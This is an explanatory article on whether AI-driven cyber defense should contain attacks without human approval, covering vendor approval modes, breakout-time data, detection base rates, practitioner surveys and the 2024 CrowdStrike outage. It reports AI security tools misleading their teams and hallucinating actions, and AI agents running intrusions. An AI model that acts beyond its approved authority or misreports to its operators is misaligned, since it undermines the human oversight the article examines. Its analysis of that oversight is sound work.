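# Should AI cyber defense act without human approval?

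## How automated security response works and where approval fits

Automated security response uses software to stop an attack on a computer system, or to repair the damage, without a person carrying out each step. The software may cut a laptop off the network, suspend an employee's account or rewrite a faulty program. Since the late 1990s, companies have sold tools that block attacks, and customers have had to choose whether to let the software act at once or have it propose an action and wait for approval. Vendors and some officials now say that attacks move too fast to wait for approval. Many practitioners answer that the software is wrong too often, that its mistakes can stop a business as thoroughly as an intruder can, and that attackers can turn it against its owner.

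The people who would approve the AI's actions usually work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. In a small firm, the SOC may be a single IT manager.

### One stolen password

Suppose an intruder has a finance employee's password and uses it at 2:10 a.m. to sign in to that employee's laptop from abroad. The laptop logs the account, the time, and the address the connection came from. The entry shows no error because the password was correct.

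Many organizations send such entries to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers logs from across the network in one place. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, explains in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) that the platform compares the entries with a baseline of ordinary activity and with rules that staff maintain. A night-time sign-in from a new country, followed by a script that lists the company's servers, matches one of those rules, so the platform raises an alert, a warning that the activity may be an attack.

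The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are genuine and which matter most. An analyst or software checks whether the worker is traveling and whether this laptop has run that script before. Phoning the worker is often the quickest check. This is the first step at which a person may be asked anything, and they only have to answer a factual question.

If the alert looks genuine, the next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. The obvious moves are to isolate the laptop and disable the account. Somebody may have to approve this too, and now they must weigh the disruption, because the finance department may be closing its quarterly books at eight o'clock. While they decide, the intruder is trying the next machine. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer or account to another, and the argument for autonomy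 depends heavily on it.

Remediation removes the attacker and fixes what let them in. Staff reset the password, delete the script and close the remote sign-in that the intruder used. These steps may also need approval, and their order matters, because wiping the laptop too early destroys the record of what the intruder did. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) divides incident response into six stages: containment, assessment of the attack's scope, preservation of evidence, eviction of the attacker, hardening against a repeat, and restoration of service. The last decision, made during restoration, is when to reconnect the laptop and turn the account back on. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff make that decision after they finish investigating, even when software carried out the containment.

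### What each action interrupts

The usual responses differ a good deal in how many people they inconvenience and in how cleanly anyone can take them back.

| Action | What it interrupts | How easily people undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Traffic between two addresses, or everything from one address | Easily, though a transfer that failed meanwhile has to run again |
| Isolate a device | Nearly all the device's network traffic, and so most of its user's work | Usually with one command, if the device can still receive it |
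| Disable an account | Everything the person signs in to, on any device | Usually with one command; jobs that ran under the account may need a restart |
| Reset a password | The intruder's sign-ins and the owner's | The owner has to prove who they are and set a new one |
| Change a firewall rule | Every user and program whose traffic matches the rule | Easily, once somebody has worked out which rule caused the trouble |
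| Patch code | Potentially anything the program does, for all its users | Staff can reinstall the old version, which brings the flaw back; damaged data may need a backup |

Microsoft's *Explain device actions* describes isolation that cuts a machine off from everything except the security service, so that staff can keep monitoring it and later release it. Microsoft also limits how long automatic isolation lasts and lets customers exempt chosen services. Release can fail, however, if the command cannot reach the machine. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from a company that runs such tools for its customers, covers this problem on laptops that send all their traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted tunnel). Once isolated, such a laptop cannot reach the security service, so the user has to disconnect the VPN or reboot. If that fails, someone has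 to run a script made for that one device.

Disabled accounts can also be re-enabled too soon. Microsoft warns that some companies run a routine job that re-enables every active employee's account, which could restore an intruder's access in the middle of an attack.

*Understanding Modern Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017) notes that blocking a shared network address also stops legitimate traffic from anyone else behind it. When a detection is uncertain, a filter can slow the traffic or lower its priority instead of dropping it, as *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) suggests. In a factory or power plant, even a correct detection may not justify a block. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, notes that simply blocking suspicious traffic there may cause more harm than the suspected attack.

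### Approval, review, or neither

Under prior approval, the system proposes an action and a person must agree before the system takes it. At 2:12 an analyst receives a request by phone to isolate the finance laptop, which stays connected until the analyst approves.

Software can also act first and leave people to review and reverse the action. The laptop goes offline at 2:12, and the analyst who opens the incident at 2:40 either keeps the isolation or lifts it. In other cases, nobody reviews the action unless the worker complains in the morning. Both responses are autonomous because no one approved them beforehand. Whether anyone reviews the action often depends on the customer's staffing, and the ability to undo it is of little use to a company where no one reads the list of actions.

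Products called "autonomous" differ in how much they do without human approval, and sometimes a single product offers a choice. Darktrace, a British security company, describes two modes in a white paper on its response product, Antigena. In "Human Confirmation Mode", staff must approve each response. In "Active Mode", the software acts alone within limits the customer has set, with actions ranging from blocking one unusual connection to freezing an account. Customers can choose the mode for the whole organization or for a single device. Darktrace presents Human Confirmation Mode as a stage in which customers build confidence before moving to Active Mode.

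Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a finer scale for Defender for Endpoint, its software for protecting individual computers. At the "full" level, the software removes anything it classifies as malicious and lists its actions, which can be undone. The "semi" levels require approval for some or all files; one requires it only for files in core folders such as the Windows directory. Requests left unanswered for seven days expire and count as rejected.

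That scale applies to cleaning up files. Containment is handled by a separate feature, automatic attack disruption, which can cut off a device or suspend an account. According to Microsoft, the "semi" level lets this feature act without manual approval. To exclude a group of computers, a customer has to set them to "no automated response," which Microsoft recommends for only a few devices. So an organization that chose "semi" because it believed a person would approve every action may already have autonomous containment, which would still cut off the finance laptop at 2:12.

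### From blocking rules to agents

Early tools, called intrusion detection systems, only looked for signs of attack and raised alerts. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, defines an intrusion prevention system as one that does the same and can also try to stop what it finds. The typical product compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Before the traffic arrived, the vendor had written the signatures and the customer's administrator had decided for each type of alert whether the system should block or only warn.

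Many administrators chose to have their systems warn rather than block. In SC Media's *Traffic control*, the network manager of Burbank, California, described running a new system as a passive listener for about a month before letting it block anything. Later, a configuration change he made cut the parks department off from the web application it used to track the city's trees, and he had to work out what had triggered the rule. Vendors were careful too. Trend Micro ships rules for important server applications in "Detect Only" mode and switches them to "Prevent" only after watching for false positives (alerts or actions aimed at harmless activity), though it makes an exception for high-risk flaws.

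Customers who bought intrusion prevention systems were often cautious about letting them block traffic. Infonetics, a market research firm, interviewed 169 people who managed these systems for a study that the vendor TippingPoint (2008) commissioned. TahawulTech reported that 91% of TippingPoint's customers had placed the device in line, where traffic must pass through it and it can block, compared with 70% of Cisco's and about 55% of Sourcefire's. Even in line, customers often left filters on alert only. The ranking deserves little weight because TippingPoint paid for the study and ranked first, but its customers and its rivals' customers were both cautious. The Gartner analyst John Pescatore told TahawulTech that users could need as much as a year to trust blocking mode.

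Five years later, *Not Your Fathers IPS* (2013) reported on 439 responses to a survey by SANS, a security training organization. About 80% of respondents used at least some automatic blocking, but 11% used it for all their traffic, and 28% limited it to events they could block with high confidence. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't be compared to find a trend, but they do show that customers came to trust automatic blocking one rule at a time.

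SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) tools extended automated response beyond the single point where a prevention system checked traffic. They send instructions to firewalls, laptops and account directories by following playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps that people write in advance. If a high-severity sign-in alert concerns an ordinary employee, a playbook for the finance laptop might isolate the machine, disable the account, open a ticket and message the on-call analyst. The people who write the playbook can require approval before any of those steps.

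With SOAR, the customer's own staff set the rule, perhaps months ahead. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends involving security staff to choose what to automate, engineers to build it, developers to judge the effect on in-house software, and lawyers or risk specialists. It cautions that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behavior for an incident and isolate it, and it considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team. Darktrace, which sells a rival approach, similarly complains that a team must do a great deal of work on its playbooks before it sees any benefit.

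Microsoft made full automation the default for customers who joined Defender for Endpoint from August 16, 2020. In January 2021, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on the company's blog, announced the same change for existing customers who had signed up for preview features. These defaults are better evidence of Microsoft's confidence in automation than of its customers', since many people never change a default.

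AI agents are systems built on a language model that plan steps and use tools to carry them out. They change who decides and when. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop: the agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out, reasons about the result and repeats. People still set the goal, the tools and the permissions beforehand, but the model chooses the steps during the incident, so nobody can read them in advance as they could a playbook. People therefore have to either approve actions during the incident or approve broader limits beforehand on what the agent may touch. After reviewing 100 papers, Nie and colleagues concluded that researchers had built agents able to act but not yet agents "whose authority is bounded."

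### How an agent gets from logs to an action

Gao and colleagues published a system in February 2026 that shows the loop in detail. They further trained a fairly small language model (14 billion parameters) on 50,000 incident descriptions paired with correct answers. The system represents an incident as six yes-or-no values, one for each of their six stages. At 2:12, all six values for the finance laptop would be "no," and the agent's task is to turn them all to "yes" as quickly as possible.

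It first reads the logs and alerts and estimates the six values. Next it guesses the attacker's tactic and predicts which alerts should follow if the guess is right. Then it proposes three candidate actions and, for each of them, simulates three complete recoveries, imagining the result of every step until all six values read "yes." The score of a candidate action *a* is its average simulated cost:

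Q(*a*) = (C₁ + C₂ + C₃) / 3

where each C is the total time of one simulated recovery. The agent carries out the action with the lowest score. If recoveries that start by isolating the laptop cost 5, 6 and 7 units, and those that start by copying its disk cost 8, 9 and 10, the scores are 6 and 9, and the agent isolates. It then compares the alerts that really arrive with its prediction. When they differ markedly, a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, suggests another tactic and the agent plans again from there. The published procedure goes straight from choice to execution; a company that wanted prior approval would have to insert it between the two.

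Gao and colleagues built this simulation to counter two known faults of language models. One is hallucination, a response that sounds plausible but is wrong for the situation, such as an order to isolate a server the company does not own. The other is context loss, in which the model loses track of earlier findings as new ones accumulate and its plan becomes incoherent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also lists poor context maintenance among agents' internal weaknesses. Simulation should filter out an invented action because such an action tends to lengthen the simulated recovery. But the same model produces the simulation, so an error in its picture of the network can survive the check.

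On recorded incidents from four datasets, the agent recovered up to 23% faster than three general-purpose models from 2025, with speed measured by actions rather than elapsed time. The team counted one unit for each action, one more for any action that GPT-5.2 judged superfluous, and 20 for a plan that never reached full recovery. The gain therefore came from shorter plans with fewer superfluous actions, and all the models had about the same rate of outright failure. The agent needed about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor to produce a five-action plan, which its designers call its main limitation. The experiments tested context loss only lightly. The step that revises the guessed tactic improved results modestly, and the team suspects this is because most of the test incidents took only about five actions, too few for the model to lose track of earlier context.

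## The case for letting defensive AI act on its own

### Half an hour, or 27 seconds

The case for autonomy rests mainly on breakout time, a measure that the American security company CrowdStrike introduced in 2018, when it reported an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes. By 2024 the average for criminal intruders was 48 minutes, and CrowdStrike (2026) put it at 29 minutes for 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. All these figures come from CrowdStrike's own cases, and the company sells software that it says speeds up response.

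CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* concludes that attackers who use AI agents will outpace defenders who respond at human speed. Unit 42, the research team of the rival vendor Palo Alto Networks, also holds that defenders must match the speed of automated attacks. If the two vendors are right, waiting for human approval gives an intruder more time to act.

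The number of minutes depends on what the approver has to do. Suppose the company requires prior approval in the earlier example, where the intruder entered the finance laptop at 2:10 a.m.

| Step | Minutes | Time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises the alert and asks to isolate the laptop | 2 | 2:12 |
| The on-call analyst wakes up and signs in | 10 | 2:22 |
| The analyst investigates | 10 | 2:32 |
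| The analyst reaches the finance manager and approves | 5 | 2:37 |
| The isolation takes effect | 1 | 2:38 |

An intruder of average speed reaches a second machine at 2:39, one minute too late to beat the analyst. If the finance manager doesn't pick up, the intruder gets there first. These durations are invented, except for the ten minutes of investigation, which come from CrowdStrike's old "1-10-60" rule (detect in one minute, investigate in ten, remediate in 60). Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, now calls that rule "kind of dead" (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*).

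Software that needs no approval and takes about two minutes after the alert would isolate the laptop at 2:14. That is still too late to stop the 27-second intruder, who reaches the second machine before the alert is raised. Dropping the approval step therefore helps against intruders who are slower than the software but faster than the analyst. With an average of 29 minutes, that probably includes many intruders, though the average doesn't show how widely their times vary.

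CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time because AI agents have begun to run whole intrusions. In September 2026 its chief executive, George Kurtz, retracted his description of the 27-second case as machine speed, calling it "human speed with better tools." Meyers told Columbus that an agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. At an Argentine healthcare organization, access controls blocked an agent's first attempt, and 29 seconds later it was trying another route. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can often use directly) from the server that checks sign-ins for the whole network.

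Some AI-run attacks take hours rather than minutes. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes a case in which, by Unit 42's estimate, agents did about two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. That is plenty of time for someone to approve isolating the affected systems.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, disclosed that an intruder had used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of its ticketing system (Muncaster, 2026, *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*). According to the institute, AI agents ran the attack from that point. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, but took another 19 hours to begin responding and nine more to contain it. Volunteers spent those 19 hours working out a containment plan, and the team had to assemble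 in person. Missing approval was therefore a small part of the problem, and software with permission to act would have helped only if it already had a suitable action to take.

### Blocking whatever is unusual

Darktrace keeps the automatic action narrow so that a mistake does little harm. Its software watches each device and builds a model of its ordinary traffic, including which servers it contacts, how much data it sends, and which colleagues' machines it connects to. When the device does something unusual, the software blocks only that activity. If the unusual behavior continues, the software widens the block.

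Heinemeyer (2019), in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response*, a Darktrace blog post, described a ransomware attack on a customer whose Darktrace software still needed human approval to act. One computer downloaded a program from a server that no other machine on the network had contacted. The software proposed blocking connections to that address and port, but nobody approved. When the computer contacted the server again, the software proposed blocking all its outgoing traffic. The computer then made more than 160,000 failed connections to other machines inside the network, evidently looking for a way in, and went quiet for four days. It then planted a malicious file on 28 devices. Eventually 40 devices were encrypting files, at which point the software would have quarantined them completely.

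The attack took five days, and a person who read the approval requests once each morning could have stopped it. So although Darktrace presents the case as showing the harm of requiring approval, it is better evidence that some organizations have nobody watching, at least at certain hours. Darktrace makes that argument too, and cites an analysis by the security firm Mandiant that over half of ransomware compromises happen outside working hours. If a company has no night shift and its AI can't act on its own at 2:12, nobody may respond until nine.

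The post also leaves out how many requests the customer's team had been receiving. If the software had proposed blocking harmless traffic 50 times that week, that would help explain why nobody reacted to the 51st request. The obvious weakness of Darktrace's method is that unusual behavior isn't always malicious. A finance laptop behaves unusually at the end of the quarter, and a new accounting service runs on a server that no machine has contacted before. An intruder who does only what the stolen account normally does may not look unusual at all. A vendor's account of one attack that its product recognized can't show how often the product raises false alarms or misses intruders.

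Darktrace is more cautious about other companies' AI. In November 2026, it released a connection that lets customers' AI assistants query its products and take some actions in them. It advised customers to keep human oversight of actions that could cause disruption.

### What "98% accuracy" measures

CrowdStrike lets customers decide when its AI system, Charlotte AI, may act on its own, an arrangement it calls "bounded autonomy." In the version announced in September 2026, customers set a level for each workflow, from approval of every action to fully autonomous execution. A company could let Charlotte isolate laptops by itself but require a person's approval before it acts on a server. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR*, the current product page, adds that the system logs every action. But the September announcement also describes agents that deliver a verdict with "staged response actions"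 and leave the decision to analysts, which is closer to prior approval than to full autonomy.

When CrowdStrike launched Charlotte's triage feature in February 2025, it claimed over 98% accuracy. According to a footnote, this is the share of Charlotte's decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's team of human analysts. Charlotte was trained on that team's past decisions, so the figure measures how well it reproduces the analysts' judgment, and a decision that matches an analyst's mistake counts as accurate.

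The figure also depends on how many alerts are genuine. Suppose that 20 alerts in 1,000 concern real attacks and the analysts identify all of them. A program that dismissed every alert would agree with the analysts 980 times and score 98%. Charlotte is surely better than that, but customers can't tell how much better because the launch announcement doesn't split the errors into missed attacks and false positives. The claim that Charlotte saves more than 40 hours of work a week comes from multiplying the average number of alerts it triages by five minutes, so 40 hours corresponds to about 480 alerts. Only CrowdStrike has published these numbers, and they don't measure how well Charlotte isolates the right machine once an alert proves genuine, which is a separate task from triage.

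As Google described them in 2025, its agents also stopped short of containing attacks. Its alert triage agent gathered evidence about an alert, gave a verdict and recorded how it reached it. CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that repairs flaws in open-source software, wrote patches, but human researchers reviewed each one before submitting it to the software's maintainers.

### Microsoft's two minutes

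Microsoft has done the most to make autonomous containment routine. It introduced automatic attack disruption in November 2022. In 2023 it extended the feature to customers who had only its endpoint software, and described it as on by default. The software combines signals from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, and cuts them off. Microsoft says the models behind these decisions include decision trees, neural networks and small language models. New detectors first run in an audit mode, which lets Microsoft check their verdicts before broad release.

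Microsoft designed its software to take a more limited action on the most critical machines. Fully isolating a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's sign-ins, could stop the whole business, so the software blocks only the functions an attacker is abusing (AvivSharon, 2025, *Automatic attack disruption*, Microsoft's blog).

Microsoft claims a confidence of 99% or higher for containment. It defines this as the precision of its detectors on real customer data, with its own models and experts judging which detections were right. Precision doesn't count attacks the software misses, or cases where it correctly detects an attack but acts on the wrong account. A precision of 99% would still be very good, but the remaining 1% matters because the software acts on so many accounts. In November 2025, Microsoft wrote that the feature had disabled nearly half a million compromised accounts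 in recent months. If 1% of those actions were mistaken, it would have disabled about 5,000 accounts for no reason. In the same post, Microsoft gave an average of three minutes to disrupt ransomware but didn't say when it started counting. Only Microsoft, which sells the software, has published these figures.

The most detailed evidence is a case at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security operations center. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. According to Microsoft, that code ran at 9:23:20 and two detectors fired. The software decided to isolate the computer 102 seconds later, issued the command 14 seconds after that, and completed the isolation in another 12 seconds, at 9:25:28, for a total of 128 seconds.

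Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials and gain lasting access. This is possible, but the timeline doesn't settle the question. Approval would have come after 9:25:02, when the software had already gathered the evidence for acting, and an analyst on duty that morning might have agreed within a minute or two. Microsoft saw no attempt to reach other machines before the isolation. Its timeline also puts the opening of the file between 8:30 and 9:22, so the attacker may have had nearly an hour on the computer before the first alert, although a table in the same post gives the time as 9:23:20. If the file was opened near 8:30, slow detection gave the attacker far more time than waiting for approval would have.

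A longer case makes a better argument for autonomy but also shows its limits. An intruder at a large educational institution already controlled an administrator's account. Microsoft reports that on the second day its software contained five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of sign-in attempts. But the intruder had other privileged accounts, and on the fifth day used them to create a Group Policy (a Windows mechanism that pushes settings to every computer in an organization) that switched off the security software. Microsoft's system then paused new policies on the devices within the intruder's reach. About ten minutes after creating the first policy, the intruder created a second one to distribute ransomware, but no machine was encrypted that way. The intruder was also sending ransomware directly from machine to machine, which did encrypt some devices, though by Microsoft's count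 about 97% of the devices under attack were not encrypted.

A request for approval could easily have gone unread in those ten minutes, and the action, a temporary pause in policy changes, caused little disruption. This is the strongest case for autonomy in Microsoft's material. The three days before it are weaker evidence, because automatic containment had slowed the intruder, as intended, but nobody had evicted them by the fifth day.

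### Fixing flaws and defending a country

AI laboratories mostly promote AI for a different job: finding and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. OpenAI belongs to Project QuiltWorks, a coalition that CrowdStrike launched to deal with the many flaws that advanced models are uncovering. Advocates of "defensive acceleration," an idea Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin set out in 2023, want society to speed up technologies that favor defenders over attackers. They often cite secure software as an example.

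Even someone who accepts all of this may want a person to approve each action. That usually works for a patch written before an attack, which can wait a day for review, but an isolation order during an attack has to take effect immediately. Patches are becoming more urgent, though. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that attackers linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of working attack code being published. A company that takes a week to approve a patch is too slow to stop those attackers, but it could fix that by reviewing patches faster.

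Britain's planned Cyber Shield would combine repair and containment on a national scale. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is developing it with the government's technology department. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes "red" agents that would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would defend against them, and these might not need a person to intervene. System owners, government bodies or regulators would set the limits. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, has spoken of "machine-speed cyber defence." The plans include blocking malicious web domains across the country, so any mistakes would also apply nationwide.

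Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, concedes that the plan "faces significant delivery challenges." Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed it, and none objected to autonomous action in principle, but they doubted that the organizations Cyber Shield would protect are ready for it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio expects old equipment and slow patching to keep many organizations from operating at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, wants to know who will act on everything the agents find. Michael Jepson, who leads a team that tests companies' defenses by attacking them, pointed out that organizations mostly fall to weak passwords and bad configuration rather than to the sophisticated attacks that Cyber Shield is meant to counter.

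### Marcus Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) that automated attacks have been faster than people for decades, so AI is not what made them fast. The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Breakout times were also falling before ChatGPT existed, so the decline CrowdStrike reports is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

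Hutchins adds that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. A current model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage a text as long as his essay. The research agent that Gao and colleagues built took about 20 minutes to plan five actions, which supports his point. His complaint applies less to Microsoft's mixture of smaller models, though it too spent most of its 128 seconds at QNET deciding what to do.

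Hutchins mainly argues that the delay comes after the SOC declares an incident. In many organizations the SOC can't order the remediation itself, so other departments meet to discuss what to do, and the process can take days. If remediation takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29, the intruder succeeds even if the SOC triages in milliseconds. The Dutch institute's 19 hours of planning fit this description. Hutchins would rather spend the money on prevention, for example by storing passwords where an intruder can't copy them and by stopping employees' computers from connecting to one another unnecessarily.

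Hutchins's claim in the essay that AI-automated attacks are extremely rare has dated quickly. In October CrowdStrike described four previously unreported attackers who used AI agents. Columbus reports that the company's threat hunters had already counted three times as many such intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The Dutch institute disclosed its attack the same month. Hutchins's argument about remediation doesn't depend on how rare these attacks are, and faster attackers make it more pressing.

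Hutchins's next recommendation is closer to the vendors' position than his title suggests. Some alerts, such as those for software that copies passwords out of a computer's memory, almost never have an innocent cause. For these, he wants the security software to quarantine the machine and lock the account immediately, without human approval. He reasons that the company can reconnect a laptop later, "but you can't un-ransom a network." Most security products can already take these steps by following a fixed rule, without a language model.

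Hutchins, a prominent critic of AI defense, thus accepts containment without human approval and disputes only that it takes AI. He is probably right about the alerts he has in mind, since a rule that fires on one unmistakable sign can act in less time than Microsoft's models took to decide. But the finance laptop gave no unmistakable sign. The password was correct, and the script that listed the servers might have belonged to an administrator. At QNET the attacker worked through a legitimate Windows program. To catch intruders like these, software has to combine several weak signals and make a judgment. Hutchins's fixed rules don't replace that judgment, so they don't answer this part of the vendors' case. The software is also most likely to be wrong when it makes such judgments.

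## The case for requiring a person's approval

### When attacks are rare

How often software cuts off a harmless machine depends on how good its detector is and on how rare attacks are, though people tend to forget the second factor. Axelsson (2000) worked out the consequences for intrusion detection, starting with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

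The same arithmetic applies to computers. A device-day is one computer watched for one day. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 device-days involve an intrusion, and that a detector catches 90% of intrusions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless device-days.

| | Device-days | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real intrusion | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 100 |

Precision = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

If a company with 1,000 laptops let its security software isolate every machine it flagged, the software would cut off about one innocent employee a day and one intruder every 11 days. If the software needed approval first, an analyst would get about one request a day and could phone the employee before approving the isolation.

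Catching every intrusion would raise the detector's precision only to 9%, because precision here depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. To reach 99% precision while catching the same nine intrusions, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 1.1 million harmless device-days, 1,100 times fewer than in the example.

Microsoft nevertheless claims 99% precision for automatic isolation. That is possible because its software combines signals before it acts. Suppose a system acts only when two detectors like the one above both fire, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both then fire on only one in a million harmless device-days, and precision rises to about 99%. But the pair catches 81% of intrusions instead of 90%, so it misses nearly twice as many. Mistakes are also often related. An administrator who runs an unusual script at night may set off both detectors. If a tenth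 of one detector's false alarms also set off the other, precision falls to 45%.

Because of this rarity, automatic containment can be accurate only if the software acts on a small, clear-cut share of cases, and somebody has to deal with the rest.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions when it worked well for other tasks, such as recommending products. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at recognizing things that resemble its training examples, while an anomaly detector has the harder task of learning what is normal and then judging activity unlike anything it has seen.

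They added that a detector's mistakes do more harm than a bad book recommendation, that good training data is scarce, and that ordinary network traffic varies enormously. A detector can flag unusual activity, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful. These problems also make such systems hard to evaluate.

The shortage of data has eased most, at least for large vendors that can learn from many customers. A survey of 536 IT and security professionals suggests that the other difficulties have eased less. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 49% were confident in AI's classification of threats without human involvement, but only 29% in its detection of abnormal behavior and 30% in its confirmation that a threat is real. Respondents also complained that AI struggles to recognize new threats. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the distinction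 that Sommer and Paxson drew.

Asked to pick the three most effective defenses against AI-enabled attacks, 48% of the same people included behavioral detection, more than chose any other defense. The two answers are compatible, because odd behavior can be a good reason for an analyst to look at a laptop without justifying software in disconnecting it.

Customers may have made the least progress in evaluation. Only 25% of respondents tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught, and 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate. Most therefore couldn't do the calculation above for their own network and would have to trust a vendor's precision figure.

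### What security staff allow

Most organizations say they still require approval. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,540 people in 14 countries, which the company conducted with AimPoint Group in October and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 14% said AI in their security operations center could take some remediation actions on its own, 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Darktrace sells software that acts without approval, so it has a commercial interest in how customers interpret the 14% figure.

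Other surveys produced quite different numbers. The security company Kai found that 32% allowed remediation without approval. The security company Backslash sponsored the SANS survey, published in July 2026. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for security operations centers.

| What respondents reported | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Their AI operates with very little oversight | Bromiley | 7% of those using AI |
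| AI can take some remediation actions alone | Darktrace | 14% |
| Remediation without approval is allowed | Kai | 32% |
| They are confident in AI's incident response decisions without a human | Bromiley | 37% |
| They use AI for automated incident response | Bromiley | 39% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in wording. For example, a company's software might delete infected files without approval but ask before it disables an account. Its staff could reasonably choose either "high" or "medium" autonomy on Darktrace's scale, but they would have to answer yes if asked whether any remediation happens without approval. The term "automated incident response" is broader still, since it could include software that gathers evidence and opens a ticket, or that isolates a laptop once an analyst agrees.

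The samples also differ, since everyone in the SANS survey worked for an organization that was using AI or planning to. Some of the gap may also reflect real change. SANS found that the share of organizations using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026.

Answers also varied by job. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said their AI could act alone, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their defenses are. Since most of its respondents were in leadership roles, the true figure could be below 14%. But analysts can also be mistaken, for example about what Microsoft's "semi" setting allows. The surveys record what respondents think their software is allowed to do, which some of them have probably never checked.

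Complaints about the tools are easier to find than opposition to them. In the SANS survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The main complaints were false positives, missed new threats and hallucination.

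Many more organizations were using AI than a year earlier, so more people had had the chance to see it fail. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, explains the increase to 63% that way. The figure does not show that respondents oppose autonomy. They were also giving AI more responsible work, and investigating incidents had overtaken anomaly detection as its most common use. Asked what improvements they wanted, 51% named agents that adapt to threats in real time and 43% named fewer false positives. These respondents want better AI, and many would presumably let it do more if they got it. For now, one respondent described treating AI as "a digital intern" whose work the team checks.

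### July 19, 2024

Security software can stop the businesses it is meant to protect, even when there is no attack. In the best-known case, a CrowdStrike update on July 19, 2024, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike published its root-cause analysis that August. The update was a small file of detection settings, one of many the company sent out to help customers' computers recognize new attack techniques. One type of setting examined 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because earlier files accepted any value for the 21st. The July file tested that value, so the program tried to read an item that wasn't there. Because the program runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic check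 had passed the file because the checking software was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That did little for computers that had already crashed, many of which staff had to repair by hand, one at a time.

Critics of autonomous defense think this shows the danger of letting privileged software change everywhere at once. AI poses the same danger. If a vendor sent all its customers a faulty detection model with permission to isolate computers, the model could cut off healthy machines in thousands of companies within minutes.

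However, the outage is a weak argument for requiring approval of each action. CrowdStrike's staff, not an AI, prepared the file and chose to release it. An administrator asked to approve it would have seen a routine update and could not have spotted the missing input. Staged release, in which a vendor sends a change to a few machines first and watches what happens, would have been an effective safeguard. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of its program but not with these files, and its analysis lists the omission among the faults to correct.

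Requiring approval would have helped incidentally, because administrators would have approved at different hours and the first companies whose computers crashed would have warned the others. A vendor can get the same benefit more reliably by releasing updates in stages.

### Turning containment against its owner

An attacker may also want the software to overreact. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper published by SANS, examines whether someone could trigger automatic containment that locks an organization out of its own systems.

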